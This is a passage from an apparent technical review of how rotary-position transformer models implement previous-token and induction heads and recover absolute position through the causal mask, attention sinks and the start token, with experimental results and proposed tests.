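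| Pythia-1.4B | L1H11 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 57% to 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | L14H26 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 74% to 40% |

Each of the two Pythia heads has the highest previous-token score in its model, and the Llama head has the second highest of 1,024. If the head with the largest effect were chosen at random in each model, the chance of ranks this high would be about one in 75 million. In Pythia-410m, the peak at the previous token also flattened, as expected if the explanation is correct.

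Cheng and colleagues left six fast pairs unrotated in the instruction-tuned version of Llama, which weakened the same head. Two different interventions therefore indicate that L14H26 finds the previous token through rotation.

Li's claim that the ablation destroys induction is too strong. Guessing among 50,000 equally likely tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the ablated model, with a loss of 2.24, still has a good deal of information about the correct token. Other previous-token heads may supply some of it.

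Most heads had almost no effect, including others that attend strongly to the previous token. They may be redundant or serve a different purpose. Li suggests that Llama's strongest previous-token head, in layer 0, is too early to contribute to induction. That is not a sufficient explanation, because a head's output remains available to later layers, and the critical head in Pythia-1.4B is in layer 1. Only a test of the connection between two particular heads can show whether one uses the other's output.

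### The circuit's formation in Pythia

Pythia's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved throughout training, so researchers can follow the circuit as it forms. Hengyu Li examined 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. In each checkpoint, Li measured attention to the previous token, induction behavior, and the weight connection between the head that eventually becomes the previous-token head and the induction heads.

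Almost nothing changed during the first 0.5 billion tokens. The circuit formed between about 1 and 4 billion tokens. In both models, the head that became the previous-token head had an average attention to the previous token of 0.37 at training step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction behavior and K-composition followed within the same period.

Li also tracked the directional fraction, described earlier, of each head's rotary weights. At step 512, the head that would become the previous-token head ranked at the 3rd or 4th percentile among heads in its model. By step 1,000, it had risen to between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Its directional fraction continued to grow slowly, from 0.500 to 0.578 by the end of training at about 300 billion tokens.

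The weight signature therefore appeared together with the behavior, not before it. In a test planned in advance, Li found that the signature could not identify the future previous-token head before the circuit formed. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the weights or the behavior changed first within the formation period. But a search based on this signature would be unreliable early in training, even if it works well at the end.

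### Theory for long inputs and unfamiliar tokens

Theoretical studies of small models suggest why the position scheme might affect how well this circuit works. Wang and Sato compared absolute and relative positions in two-layer models. In their training data, each trigger token always had the same token after it, so the model could learn to predict that token from an earlier occurrence of the trigger.

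For absolute positions, they build on a theorem by Bietti and colleagues about the first steps of training. The learned link from position t to position t − 1 has a strength roughly proportional to

P(first trigger at t − 1) / t

With learned absolute positions, the model must learn a separate link for each position, and these links are weaker later in the text. If the trigger is equally likely at both positions, the link at position 200 is a twentieth as strong as the one at position 10. With relative positions, examples from every part of the text strengthen the same link to "one token back", so that link works equally well everywhere.

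An experiment with sequences of 256 tokens gave the predicted result. The model with relative positions learned more than 90% of the desired links. The model with absolute positions failed to learn most of the links beyond position 128, although its training sequences were twice that long.

This result doesn't directly apply to GPT-2. The theory assumes that position vectors are nearly at right angles, so learning about one position doesn't help with the next. In GPT-2, the helix lets one matrix work for many positions, and some previous-token heads also rely on the causal mask and on earlier heads. The theory is better evidence that absolute positions can make learning uneven than that GPT-2's circuit fails halfway through its context.

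Relative positions have a different weakness in Wang and Sato's model. The previous-token head learns to attend one token back separately for each query token. It hasn't learned to do this for tokens that never appeared in training, so the induction circuit fails on them. A head that matches only absolute positions still works because it doesn't depend on the token's identity.

Wang and Sato used a simplified relative scheme that adds an offset vector to each key, not rotary embeddings. A rotary previous-token head works for a new token if the token's query and key have nearly the same direction as those of other tokens. In Qwen's L0H6, the large biases should ensure this for almost any token. In Gemma and Llama, a new token's embedding would need to share the component that the head amplifies. Cheng and colleagues' random-token test doesn't settle this, because the models had seen those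 tokens during training, though not in that order.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce the circuit in a two-layer rotary model. The text consists of items and numerical labels, followed by a final item whose label the model must predict. By the end of training, the first layer attends almost entirely to the previous token, and the second layer attends to the labels that followed earlier copies of the final item.

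Their assumptions limit what the proof says about real models.

- The frequencies for content are at most on the order of 1/N² for a text of N tokens, so rotation hardly affects the match. If we take the constant to be 1, a text of 1,000 tokens requires frequencies below 0.000001. The slowest pair in a 128-coordinate head turns about 115 times too fast for this at base 10,000, and about 2.5 times too fast at base 500,000.
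- The second layer's keys read the first layer's output from the start, so K-composition is part of the design.
- The procedure trains the first layer before the second. The previous-token head forms first because of this order, so the proof doesn't explain why it would do so in ordinary training.

The proof does establish that gradient descent can find both attention patterns once these conditions hold.

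Muşat and colleagues instead train both layers together and prove that the parts of the circuit emerge in a fixed order. The time this takes grows roughly with the square of the context length. Their model has position vectors in the residual stream, so the result may not hold for rotary models.

### Experiments with induction in other rotary models

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, compared position schemes in small two-layer models that had to label a new item using labeled examples in the text. Models with rotary embeddings or ALiBi had weaker previous-token and induction attention and lower accuracy than models with absolute positions. A model with both absolute positions and rotation fell in between.

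The gap narrowed when the training data contained more classes and more repeated ones. With eight examples and sufficiently complex data, all four designs could reach nearly perfect accuracy. Rotation therefore made the circuit harder to learn in this setting, but not impossible. Hengyu Li's small models also formed the circuit sooner with absolute positions.

A rotary head can attend to an exact offset if its queries and keys are nearly constant. Huang and colleagues suggest that rotation lacks the discrete offset cues of absolute positions, but their data may make nearly constant queries and keys unusually difficult to produce. The items and labels are random vectors centered on zero, so they have no shared component that a head could amplify, whereas the token embeddings of Gemma and Llama do. Adding a constant component to every input vector would test whether the lack of one explains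 the difference.

The study also tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a rotary model that processes text and images, on 50 two-choice questions. Disabling its five strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.65, and disabling its five strongest induction heads reduced it to 0.58. With both groups disabled, accuracy was 0.56, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The result for induction heads is fairly persuasive, but with only 50 questions, the smaller drop for previous-token heads could be due to chance.

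Some heads perform an operation similar to induction, but on meanings instead of exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads from concept induction heads, which help with tasks such as translating a list of words. The two types overlap to different degrees in different rotary models. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling token induction heads also impaired translation and finding synonyms. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling concept induction heads impaired the copying of nonsense tokens. A test on random tokens can therefore identify a head but miss some of what it does.

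The connection between layers may also involve more than one pair of heads. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, propose that early attention layers pass information to later ones through a shared subspace, a limited set of directions in the residual stream. If so, disabling one previous-token head might have little effect because others would still write to the same subspace.

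### The order of tests

Tests of a suspected induction head in a rotary model should first examine the head's behavior, then the connection between heads and the role of rotation.

1. **Vary the distance between repeats.** Use blocks of 50, 500 and 1,000 random tokens, each repeated once. For a block of length L, an induction head should attend L − 1 tokens back, so its peak should move from offset 49 to 499 and then 999. A head with a fixed offset will not follow. In a layer with a sliding window, use only blocks that fit inside it.
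2. **Test copying.** Check that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Without this, the head does only half of what defines an induction head.
3. **Find possible sources.** Rank earlier heads by the strength of their K-composition with this head, using W(d) at the offsets of the repeats instead of only W(0). Treat the ranking as a list of candidates, since two heads can have compatible weights without using the connection.
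4. **Change the record.** At one position, replace what the previous-token head wrote about "blue" with what it would have written about "green", but only where the induction head's keys read it. Attention from a later "blue" should fall at that position, and attention from a later "green" should rise.
5. **Check the query side.** Replace earlier heads' outputs only where the induction head's queries read them. A large effect would point to Q-composition, possibly with a more complex match or a substitute for pointer arithmetic.
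6. **Disrupt rotation in the previous-token head.** Remove its sine terms, as Li did, and check both its attention and the induction loss. Apply the same change to other previous-token heads for comparison. If each has little effect alone, change several together, because they may compensate for each other.
7. **Find the coordinates that carry the match.** In the induction head, measure how much each rotary pair and the unrotated coordinates favor the correct key over the others. Repeat this at several distances. Over long distances, slow or unrotated coordinates should provide most of the advantage.
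8. **Separate content from rotation in the induction head.** Remove the slow pairs in one run and leave them unrotated in another. Removing them should weaken the match if the head relies on them. Leaving them unrotated should change little, unless the head also uses their slow rotation to choose between several earlier matches.

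## Finding absolute position inside a rotary model

With rotation, position affects an attention score only through the offset between two tokens. Rotary models can still distinguish early tokens from late ones. This information comes from the causal mask and the first token, so an analyst can't read it from a table of weights, as one can in GPT-2.

### Models that learn position without an encoding

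The first evidence came from models with no position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) studied such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and could estimate each token's absolute position from the models' internal vectors. These models predicted text only slightly worse than models with position encodings. Transformers that predict masked words and have no causal mask didn't learn position this way.

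Position can be recovered even from an untrained causal transformer. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, did this with random, frozen weights, and did so more accurately in models with more layers.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the first layer of such a model can recover absolute position and that later layers can turn it into relative position. One simple way to recover absolute position is for a head to attend evenly to all available tokens, with a value of 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. At position m, the head averages m + 1 values, so its output is 1/(m + 1). This gives 0.5 at position 1, 0.1 at position 9 and 0.01 at position 99.

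This signal is much coarser late in a text, where it changes by only about 0.0001 between positions 99 and 100. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that using it to tell neighboring positions apart requires ever larger weights as the text grows, which makes it weaker than learned absolute positions.

In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that the mask can affect attention scores without a start token or any trained weights. In the simplest version of their proof, all token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The first layer adds to each token a weighted average of itself and the tokens before it. A given token then has the same dot product with every earlier token. But the earliest tokens have longer vectors because they average fewer unrelated vectors, so normalization shrinks their scores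 more. In the second layer, the tenth token has a score of 0.068 with the first token and 0.106 with the ninth.

Kim and colleagues then looked for effects of absolute position in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the attention scores over 1,000 texts and subtracted the mean for each offset. If only the offset mattered, nothing would remain. From the second layer on, patterns remained with magnitudes of up to about 1, compared with about 10 for the scores themselves.

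### The softmax denominator

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace absolute position in rotary models to two sources. The first is the softmax. Suppose a head's score is f(d), which depends only on the offset d. The weight that a query at m gives to a key at n is then

weight(m, n) = exp f(m − n) / Zₘ, with Zₘ = exp f(0) + exp f(1) + … + exp f(m)

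The softmax numerator depends only on the offset between query and key. But the causal mask hides all tokens after the query's absolute position m, so the denominator has m + 1 terms and depends on m.

How long the effect lasts depends on the head. If f is the same at every offset, the previous token's weight is 1/(m + 1), which keeps falling throughout the text. If exp f(d) halves with each step back, the previous token's weight is 0.33 at position 1, 0.29 at position 2 and almost exactly 0.25 from position 10 onward. A head that attends mainly to nearby tokens therefore gets very little position information from its denominator after the first few tokens.

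The denominator changes a head's attention weights but not its scores. It can affect scores only in later layers, through what the head adds to the residual stream.

### The first token's fixed course

The second source is the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its embedding alone determines its residual stream in every layer. Llama and Mistral prompts normally begin with the same start token. When Ruscio and colleagues ran eight prompts through Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the first token's vectors were identical across prompts in every layer they checked. In the Llama model, the vector's length grew from 1.1 at the embedding to 594 by layer 5, about 14 times the length of a typical token's vector.

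Qwen2.5-3B adds no start token, so this course depends on the first word of the text. Ruscio and colleagues varied that word and measured the output at position 64 of L5H10, a head that reads strongly from the sink. The word's identity explained 91% of the variance along the main direction of the head's output.

A fixed vector copied from the first token can't by itself encode a later token's position, but the amount a head copies can vary with the softmax denominator. The offset from a query back to the first token also equals the query's absolute position, so a rotary head that can identify the first token can use ordinary rotation to measure absolute position.

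### Measuring leakage

Ruscio and colleagues use the term leakage for absolute-position information in attention scores. For each head, they first predict the score from the offset alone, with a separate free value for every offset. They then add the positions m and n as predictors and measure how much more of the variance the model explains:

leakage = R²(offsets, m and n) − R²(offsets)

R² is the share of the variance in the scores that the predictors explain. Since m − n is already in the first model, m and n together add only one new quantity.

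A linear function of the offset would be a misleading baseline because rotary scores are sums of cosines. For example, a head's score could be 1 at offsets 0 and 2 and −1 at offset 1, in a sample with one pair at each offset.

| Query position | Offset | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |

The best linear fit on the offset is flat and explains none of the variation. Adding the query's position explains all of it, so the leakage appears to be 1 even though the head uses only the offset. If the baseline instead fits a separate value for each offset, it explains all the variation by itself and the leakage is 0.

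Ruscio and colleagues applied the measure to 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, sampling 4,000 query-key pairs per head. The highest leakage in any head was 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.24 in Mistral-7B. Average leakage was much lower, between 0.012 and 0.018 across the models in the study. The average in Llama-3.2-1B was about the same for random tokens, so that average doesn't depend on meaningful text.

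### How much could come from the start token alone

Leakage was concentrated in the first 25 tokens. The table compares the measured averages with a calculation for a hypothetical head that gives one score to the key at position 0 and a second score to all the others. The calculation counts every query-key pair equally and fits each row separately.

| Query position | Imaginary head | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
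|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.429 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.254 |
| 5–11 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| 12–24 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 25–49 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 50–99 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 100–199 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The imaginary head can recognize the first token but can't tell any other positions apart. But its leakage is close to the measured averages, which suggests that much of the average leakage comes from an unusual key at position 0. Ruscio and colleagues instead attribute the concentration to the softmax denominator, which changes fastest at the start of the text. However, they measure leakage in the scores before the softmax, where the denominator has no direct effect.

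Over a whole 256-token text, the imaginary head's leakage would be only about 0.012, so the heads with leakage of 0.05 to 0.24 probably have position information beyond what the first token provides. The imaginary head's leakage would also halve whenever the text doubled in length. In the early Llama-3.2-1B heads that Ruscio and colleagues tested at different lengths, leakage fell more slowly, roughly as the inverse square root of the length above 80 tokens. The exact figures depend on how they sampled the pairs. Repeating the measurement without the key at position 0 would show how much leakage remains.

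### Removing the causal mask

To separate their two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models. Every query's denominator then sums over all 256 tokens. Average leakage fell to 35% of its original value in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral-7B and 9% in Qwen2.5-3B. They attribute what remains to the residual stream and what disappeared to the mask:

leakage = mask part + residual-stream part

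They state that they assume this additivity and that it holds only approximately. It can fail because removing the mask changes the vectors throughout the network. The first token can then attend to the whole text, so its vectors depend on the tokens after it.

An indirect check compared two ways of disrupting rotation, switching it off and shuffling its frequencies. If both act on the same part of the residual stream, they should raise leakage by similar factors. The factors were similar in the Llama model (2.88 and 2.71) and Mistral (2.14 and 2.12), but differed more in Qwen (3.24 and 2.42).

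Other results also fit the assumption poorly. For queries at positions 5 to 11, leakage in the Llama model was 0.090 without the mask and 0.080 with it, which would make the mask part negative. The residual-stream share was between 50% and 70% in every layer of that model, but the overall share was 35%. If both came from the same pairs, the overall share would have to lie within the range for the layers. The experiment shows that the mask matters, but the exact split is unreliable.

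The differences between models are also hard to interpret. Ruscio and colleagues attribute Qwen's small remainder to its rotary frequencies, but Qwen is also the only one of the three models without a start token. Without the mask, nothing marks Qwen's first token as special, whereas Llama and Mistral still have a recognizable token at position 0. Running those two without their start token would help distinguish the two explanations.

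Ruscio and colleagues then replaced the start token's embedding with that of a random token in Llama-3.2-3B, still without the mask. Leakage for queries at positions 0 to 4 fell from 0.115 to 0.068, a drop of 40%, so the start token's identity accounts for part of the remaining leakage at early positions. But because the mask was off, this doesn't directly measure how much the token's fixed course in normal use contributes.

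Replacing the first token's stream in every layer with an average of mid-text vectors had the opposite effect, raising leakage by 28%. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that the replacement introduced variation between texts at a position that is normally constant.

### Moving or replacing the start token

The first token is usually an attention sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sink follows the start token or stays at position 0 by swapping the start token with the sixteenth token. The table gives the share of heads in which each token received more than 30% of the attention on average.

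| Model | First token, before swap | First token, after swap | Start token in sixteenth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 17% | 64% |

In the Llama models, the first token remains a sink whatever it is, and the start token becomes a second one. In Mistral, the sink mostly moves with the start token.

Ruscio and colleagues conclude more generally that sinks follow the token. When they moved the start token to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, a strong sink appeared there, although a weaker one remained at position 0. Replacing the start token with a random uncommon one almost eliminated the sink.

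That last result conflicts with *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same model with the start token removed. The share of heads with a sink at position 0 fell only from 90% to 79%, and it hardly changed from the third layer on. In Mistral, the share fell from 87% to 2%. Kiya and colleagues also found a lasting sink at position 0 in Llama models, so the evidence favors the view that these models can form one without the start token.

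A rotary model can identify the first position because the first token attends only to itself. Later tokens average several value vectors, which partly cancel, so their attention outputs tend to be shorter. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, Peng and colleagues found that the first layer's attention output had a length of 0.87 at position 0, 0.79 at position 2 and 0.59 at position 64. Within two layers, the feed-forward layers turn the unmixed output at position 0 into a very long vector in a nearly fixed direction.

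Kiya and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. The share of heads with an attention sink at that token rose from almost zero to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and 51% in Qwen2-7B. In Mistral it rose only from 4% to 15%.

An earlier paper by Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, *What are you sinking?* (2025), links the sink to the first position's rotation of zero. The zero rotation can't be a sufficient explanation, because numbering the positions from 100 instead of 0 would leave every offset and every score unchanged. Kiya and colleagues also gave the first key the rotation of a random later position, and the share of heads with a sink in Llama-3.2-3B fell only from 92% to 91%.

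Other sinks can appear well after the start. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* that some tokens behave normally in early layers and become sinks in middle layers. In one text given to DeepSeek-14B, these tokens were at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. Such sinks occurred in several Qwen families but not in Llama-3.1 or Phi-4. These sinks can make a head appear to favor particular positions when it is responding to particular tokens.

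### Position vectors in the residual stream

Song and Zhong computed a position vector for each position in GPT-2 by averaging the residual stream at that position over many texts. Dong, Li and colleagues applied this method to versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different position encodings (*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, 2024).

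After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct position vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors were spread out across all positions. Dong and colleagues also prove that position information can be missing from a head's mean output. If a head attends evenly to tokens drawn from the same distribution, its mean output is the same at every position, but the variance can still fall with position because later outputs average over more tokens.

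To find out where later tokens get their position vectors, Dong and colleagues changed the values of earlier tokens. In the rotary model, they removed the part of the first four tokens' position vectors that differs from the average over all positions. The cosine similarity between the old and new position vectors of tokens beyond 256 fell to 0.17, and perplexity rose from 6.06 to more than 1,000. The same change to tokens 4 to 256 had almost no effect.

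They conclude that later tokens' position information depends on the first tokens. But removing the first tokens' values entirely did much less damage, with a similarity of 0.84 and a perplexity of 11.98. Attention sinks probably explain this. A sink's value vector is usually short, so heads can attend to it without adding much to the residual stream. Removing only its difference from the average leaves a vector of ordinary length, which many heads then copy into the stream. The rise in perplexity could therefore come from disrupting the sink as well as from losing position information.

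Removing position vectors from queries and keys also greatly weakened the sinks in the rotary model. An average vector at position 0 contains whatever makes that token a sink, so the result doesn't show that the sink depends on a general position signal.

Yedidia's method of repeating one token 1,024 times doesn't work on rotary models that have no start token. If all the tokens are identical, so are their values, and every weighted average of them is the same vector. Within each layer, the residual stream is therefore the same at every position. For the same reason, such a model can't number a row of identical tokens. In *StableMask* (2024), rotary models averaged only 25% to 43% accuracy on three tasks that require absolute position, including numbering identical tokens.

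### Features that track position in Gemma 2

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find position features in a rotary model, as they did in GPT-2. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. For each feature, they measured how strongly the residual stream points in its direction and compared this with the distance from the start of the text, from the last line break and from the last period. They counted a feature as positional if the rank correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

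Features that track distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model. Those that track distance from the start of a paragraph or sentence are mostly in the first ten layers. Extra line breaks that Sun and colleagues inserted for formatting had little effect on the paragraph features, so these features seem to respond to real paragraph boundaries.

A rank correlation finds features that rise or fall steadily with distance. It would miss a feature that is active only in the middle of a text, as many of GPT-2's position features are. It also doesn't show that the model uses the features it finds. Testing that would require changing a feature and checking whether a head or prediction changes as expected.

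### A protein model that detects the first position

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, traced a signal of absolute position to a model's prediction. They studied ESM2-8M, a six-layer rotary model that fills in masked amino acids in protein sequences. Proteins usually begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model predicts it for a masked first position almost regardless of the rest of the sequence. In one test, methionine was the top prediction for 57 of 63 varied sequences.

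The model has no causal mask, so every query's softmax denominator sums over the whole sequence, and the model can't infer a query's position from the number of available tokens. Instead, it detects the first amino acid by its offset from the start token, in the following steps. Heads and layers are numbered from one here.

1. Heads in earlier layers attend to the start token when the masked position comes directly after it. Rotation produces most of this preference.
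2. These heads copy information from the start token into the masked token's residual stream.
3. Head L6H8 uses this information in its query, attends to the start token and writes a signal that favors methionine.

Jedryszek and Crook tested what makes the query in L6H8 specific to the first position by transferring parts of it to masked tokens elsewhere in the sequence. Transferring the unrotated query led the model to predict methionine in 34% of cases, while applying the first position's rotation to the local query did so in 1%. Transferring the complete rotated query did so in 93%, so the head depends on both the information from earlier layers and the right rotation.

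They then changed only the rotation of L6H8's query, as if the masked token were farther along the sequence. Methionine's lead over other amino acids rose and fell about every six tokens, which matches the fastest pair's wavelength of 6.28 tokens.

The position signal also changed the length of the query. In the fastest pair, the query's length was 1.14 at the first position and 0.15 at position 10. Rotation can't change a vector's length, so this difference must come from the output of earlier layers. Across all pairs, changes in length accounted for 39% of the difference in score between the first position and internal positions, and changes in direction accounted for the other 61%.

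Removing rotation from the masked token in any single layer didn't stop the full model from predicting methionine at the first position. An isolated version of the circuit predicted methionine at 41% of internal positions with rotation and at every position without it, so rotation helps restrict the prediction to the first position. In the full model, other circuits also suppress methionine elsewhere.

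The model is small and its task is very simple. Its circuit detects the position next to the start token, which is much easier than distinguishing position 500 from position 501.

### Separating position from the start token

A position effect in a language model could come from the distance to the start token, the number of tokens available, an attention sink, or changes in content. As far as possible, the following tests change only one of these at a time.

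1. **Leave out the sinks.** Find tokens that receive much of the attention in many heads. Wong and colleagues also looked for tokens whose residual streams had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's. Measure leakage again without these keys, and report the first 25 queries separately. If the leakage disappears, the head may only be recognizing a sink.
2. **Move the same passage.** Put it after 50, 200 and 800 tokens of unrelated text, using several different texts at each length. If the effect depends on the length and not on which text comes first, content is an unlikely explanation.
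3. **Change only the distance to the start token.** Keep the text the same, but add 100 to the position number of every token except the first. The number of tokens and all other offsets stay the same. If the effect changes, it depends on rotation relative to the first token. Adding 100 to every position number, including the first, should change nothing and is a useful check on the code.
4. **Change only the number of available tokens.** Prevent the passage from attending to some of the earlier text, but leave the sinks visible and keep all position numbers. This changes the softmax denominator without changing any offset. Hide different parts of the text in separate runs, because the hidden tokens also contain content.
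5. **Replace the start token, then remove it.** Keep the other tokens' position numbers the same. A Llama model will probably form a new sink at the first remaining token, while Mistral may not, so measure the sink each time. If the position effect disappears only when the sink does, the two may depend on the same mechanism.
6. **Transfer a position vector.** At an ordinary token, replace the average vector for its position with the one for another position. If the head then behaves as if the token had moved, it uses position information in the residual stream. Compare this with an equally large change in a random direction.

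The third and sixth tests can give different results for the same head. If stretching the distance to the start token affects the head but transferring a position vector doesn't, the head probably measures the distance through its own rotation. If the transfer affects the head, earlier layers have written the position into the residual stream, and applying the third test to one layer at a time can help find where.

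## Testing whether a GPT-2 finding holds in a rotary model

A few studies have applied the same analysis to models with different position schemes. They show that heads with the same behavior can have quite different weights.

### Previous-token heads in seven models

Hengyu Li compared previous-token heads in seven trained models. GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B have learned absolute positions, BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi, and Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B use rotary embeddings.

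The comparison measures how rotational a head's matrix QᵀK is. Some matrices only stretch, shrink or flip vectors along fixed directions. The factors by which they do so, called eigenvalues, are ordinary real numbers. A rotation in a plane generally leaves no direction fixed, and its eigenvalues are complex numbers. Li's measure is

rotational share = Σ |imaginary part of λ| / Σ |λ|

where the sums run over all the eigenvalues λ. A symmetric matrix scores 0. A rotation by an angle a has the eigenvalues cos a ± i sin a, so a rotation by 30 degrees scores 0.5 and one by 90 degrees scores 1. Pythia's heads score about 0.61 before training, when their weights are random, so a high score doesn't by itself show that training built a rotation.

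Li ranked the heads in each model by this measure and found where the five that attend most strongly to the previous token fell in the ranking. The table gives their median percentile.

| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | Rotary, 25% of coordinates | 0.89 |
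| Pythia-1.4B | Rotary, 25% of coordinates | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary, all coordinates | 0.79 |

All three rotary models rank above the other four. There are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/35, or 0.029, the lowest p-value possible with seven models. The rotary models still ranked above the rest when Li used the top one, three or ten heads, or left out any one model. Head size doesn't explain the ranking, because GPT-2, OPT and Pythia-410m all have heads with 64 coordinates.

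However, the calculation treats the two Pythia models as independent. Counting them as one family would raise the lowest possible p-value to 1/15, or 0.067. There is some evidence that the models' shared developer and training data don't explain the result. GPT-Neo comes from the same developer as Pythia and was trained on the same text collection, the Pile, but its previous-token heads rank lowest of all.

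Li also ran placebo tests on GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo, which don't use rotary embeddings. In the rotary models, the directional fraction of a head's rotary weights correlates with attention to the previous token. Li computed the same fraction for the placebo models by pairing their coordinates as if they rotated. The correlations were between −0.14 and −0.06, and none was statistically significant, so the method didn't find a rotary signature in these models.

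In Li's test with shuffled pairs, described earlier, the true pairs explained more than shuffled ones in Pythia-410m (p = 0.039), but not reliably in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.12). The evidence that the exact pairs and frequencies matter for this link is therefore weaker.

The rotational share also doesn't directly detect the rotation that finds the previous token. In the ideal head described earlier, all tokens have the same query and the same key. If w is a direction in which every token has the same component, the head's matrices can be Q = u wᵀ and K = v wᵀ, which gives

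QᵀK = (u · v) w wᵀ

This matrix is symmetric and scores 0, so the high scores in trained rotary heads must come from other parts of their matrices. Li found that the strongest previous-token heads still score close to a random matrix, while the median for all heads falls to between 0.40 and 0.45 during training. Perhaps training makes most heads less rotational because they match content, and previous-token heads change less because they don't match content.

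### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts in GPT-2

Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which gives the same score when two tokens swap places, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign. Li removed each part in turn from every head in GPT-2 small. The resulting increases in loss on held-out text, summed over the 144 heads, were 2.60 for the symmetric part and 0.39 for the antisymmetric part.

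On an induction task, a few heads depended strongly on the antisymmetric part. Removing it from L5H1, an induction head, raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from 81% to 17%. Removing it from L4H11, the previous-token head, raised the loss by about half. The loss barely changed when it was removed from two other induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9.

The induction circuit may explain why L5H1 is so sensitive. An ideal induction head matches the query's token with the predecessor recorded at the key. The head's symmetric part gives half of that score plus half of the score for the reverse match, between the key's token and the predecessor recorded at the query. In the earlier example, "blue fox ran home blue", the last "blue" would match both "fox" and "home" at half strength. This doesn't explain why the other two induction heads are less sensitive,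 but they may be redundant.

Li's ablation of rotary heads removes the sine terms and leaves QᵀK unchanged, so its effects aren't directly comparable with these.

### Small models with one route blocked

To test whether a model needs a particular solution, Li trained two-layer attention-only models from scratch and penalized certain kinds of weights. A random rule assigned every token a successor, and the text followed it 90% of the time. The rule changed with every sequence, so the models had to learn induction. Li trained five models for each row of the table.

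| Position scheme | Constraint | Training steps until induction formed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 600 |
| Learned | Symmetric QᵀK | 1,740 |
| Rotary | None | 940 |
| Rotary | Symmetric QᵀK | About 1,560 |
| Rotary | No sine terms | About 1,300 |

Every version eventually learned the task as well as the models without constraints. Training found another route each time, but it took longer.

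In the rotary models without sine terms, a head gives the same score to the token before the query and the token after it. The causal mask hides the token after, so the head can still find the previous token if offset 1 scores higher than offset 0. Two pairs of dimensions with frequencies 0.5 and 1 can do this if they contribute 10 cos(0.5d) − 3.1 cos(d) to the score at offset d.

| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
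|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.90 | 7.10 | 6.69 | 3.78 |

The previous token leads by only 0.20. With the same amplitudes and the ideal phases, it would lead by 2.65. A head without sine terms therefore needs much larger amplitudes or a better combination of pairs, which may partly explain why training took longer.

The results for learned positions are harder to reconcile. In the small models, requiring symmetry nearly tripled training time, because the solution they learn quickly is antisymmetric. But Li describes the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo as symmetric and content-like. Li suggests that large models can reach the symmetric solution because they train on about a thousand times more data. In a companion note, Li found that encouraging the symmetric solution without banning the antisymmetric one made training only 1.3 times as long. This suggests that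 the symmetric solution is hard to find but not inherently slow to learn.

Another possible explanation is that a low rotational share doesn't guarantee symmetry. The matrix with rows (2, 3) and (0, 1) has real eigenvalues, 2 and 1, so its rotational share is 0 even though it is far from symmetric. Across all of GPT-2's heads, the antisymmetric part is relatively larger in heads that attend more to the previous token (correlation 0.47).

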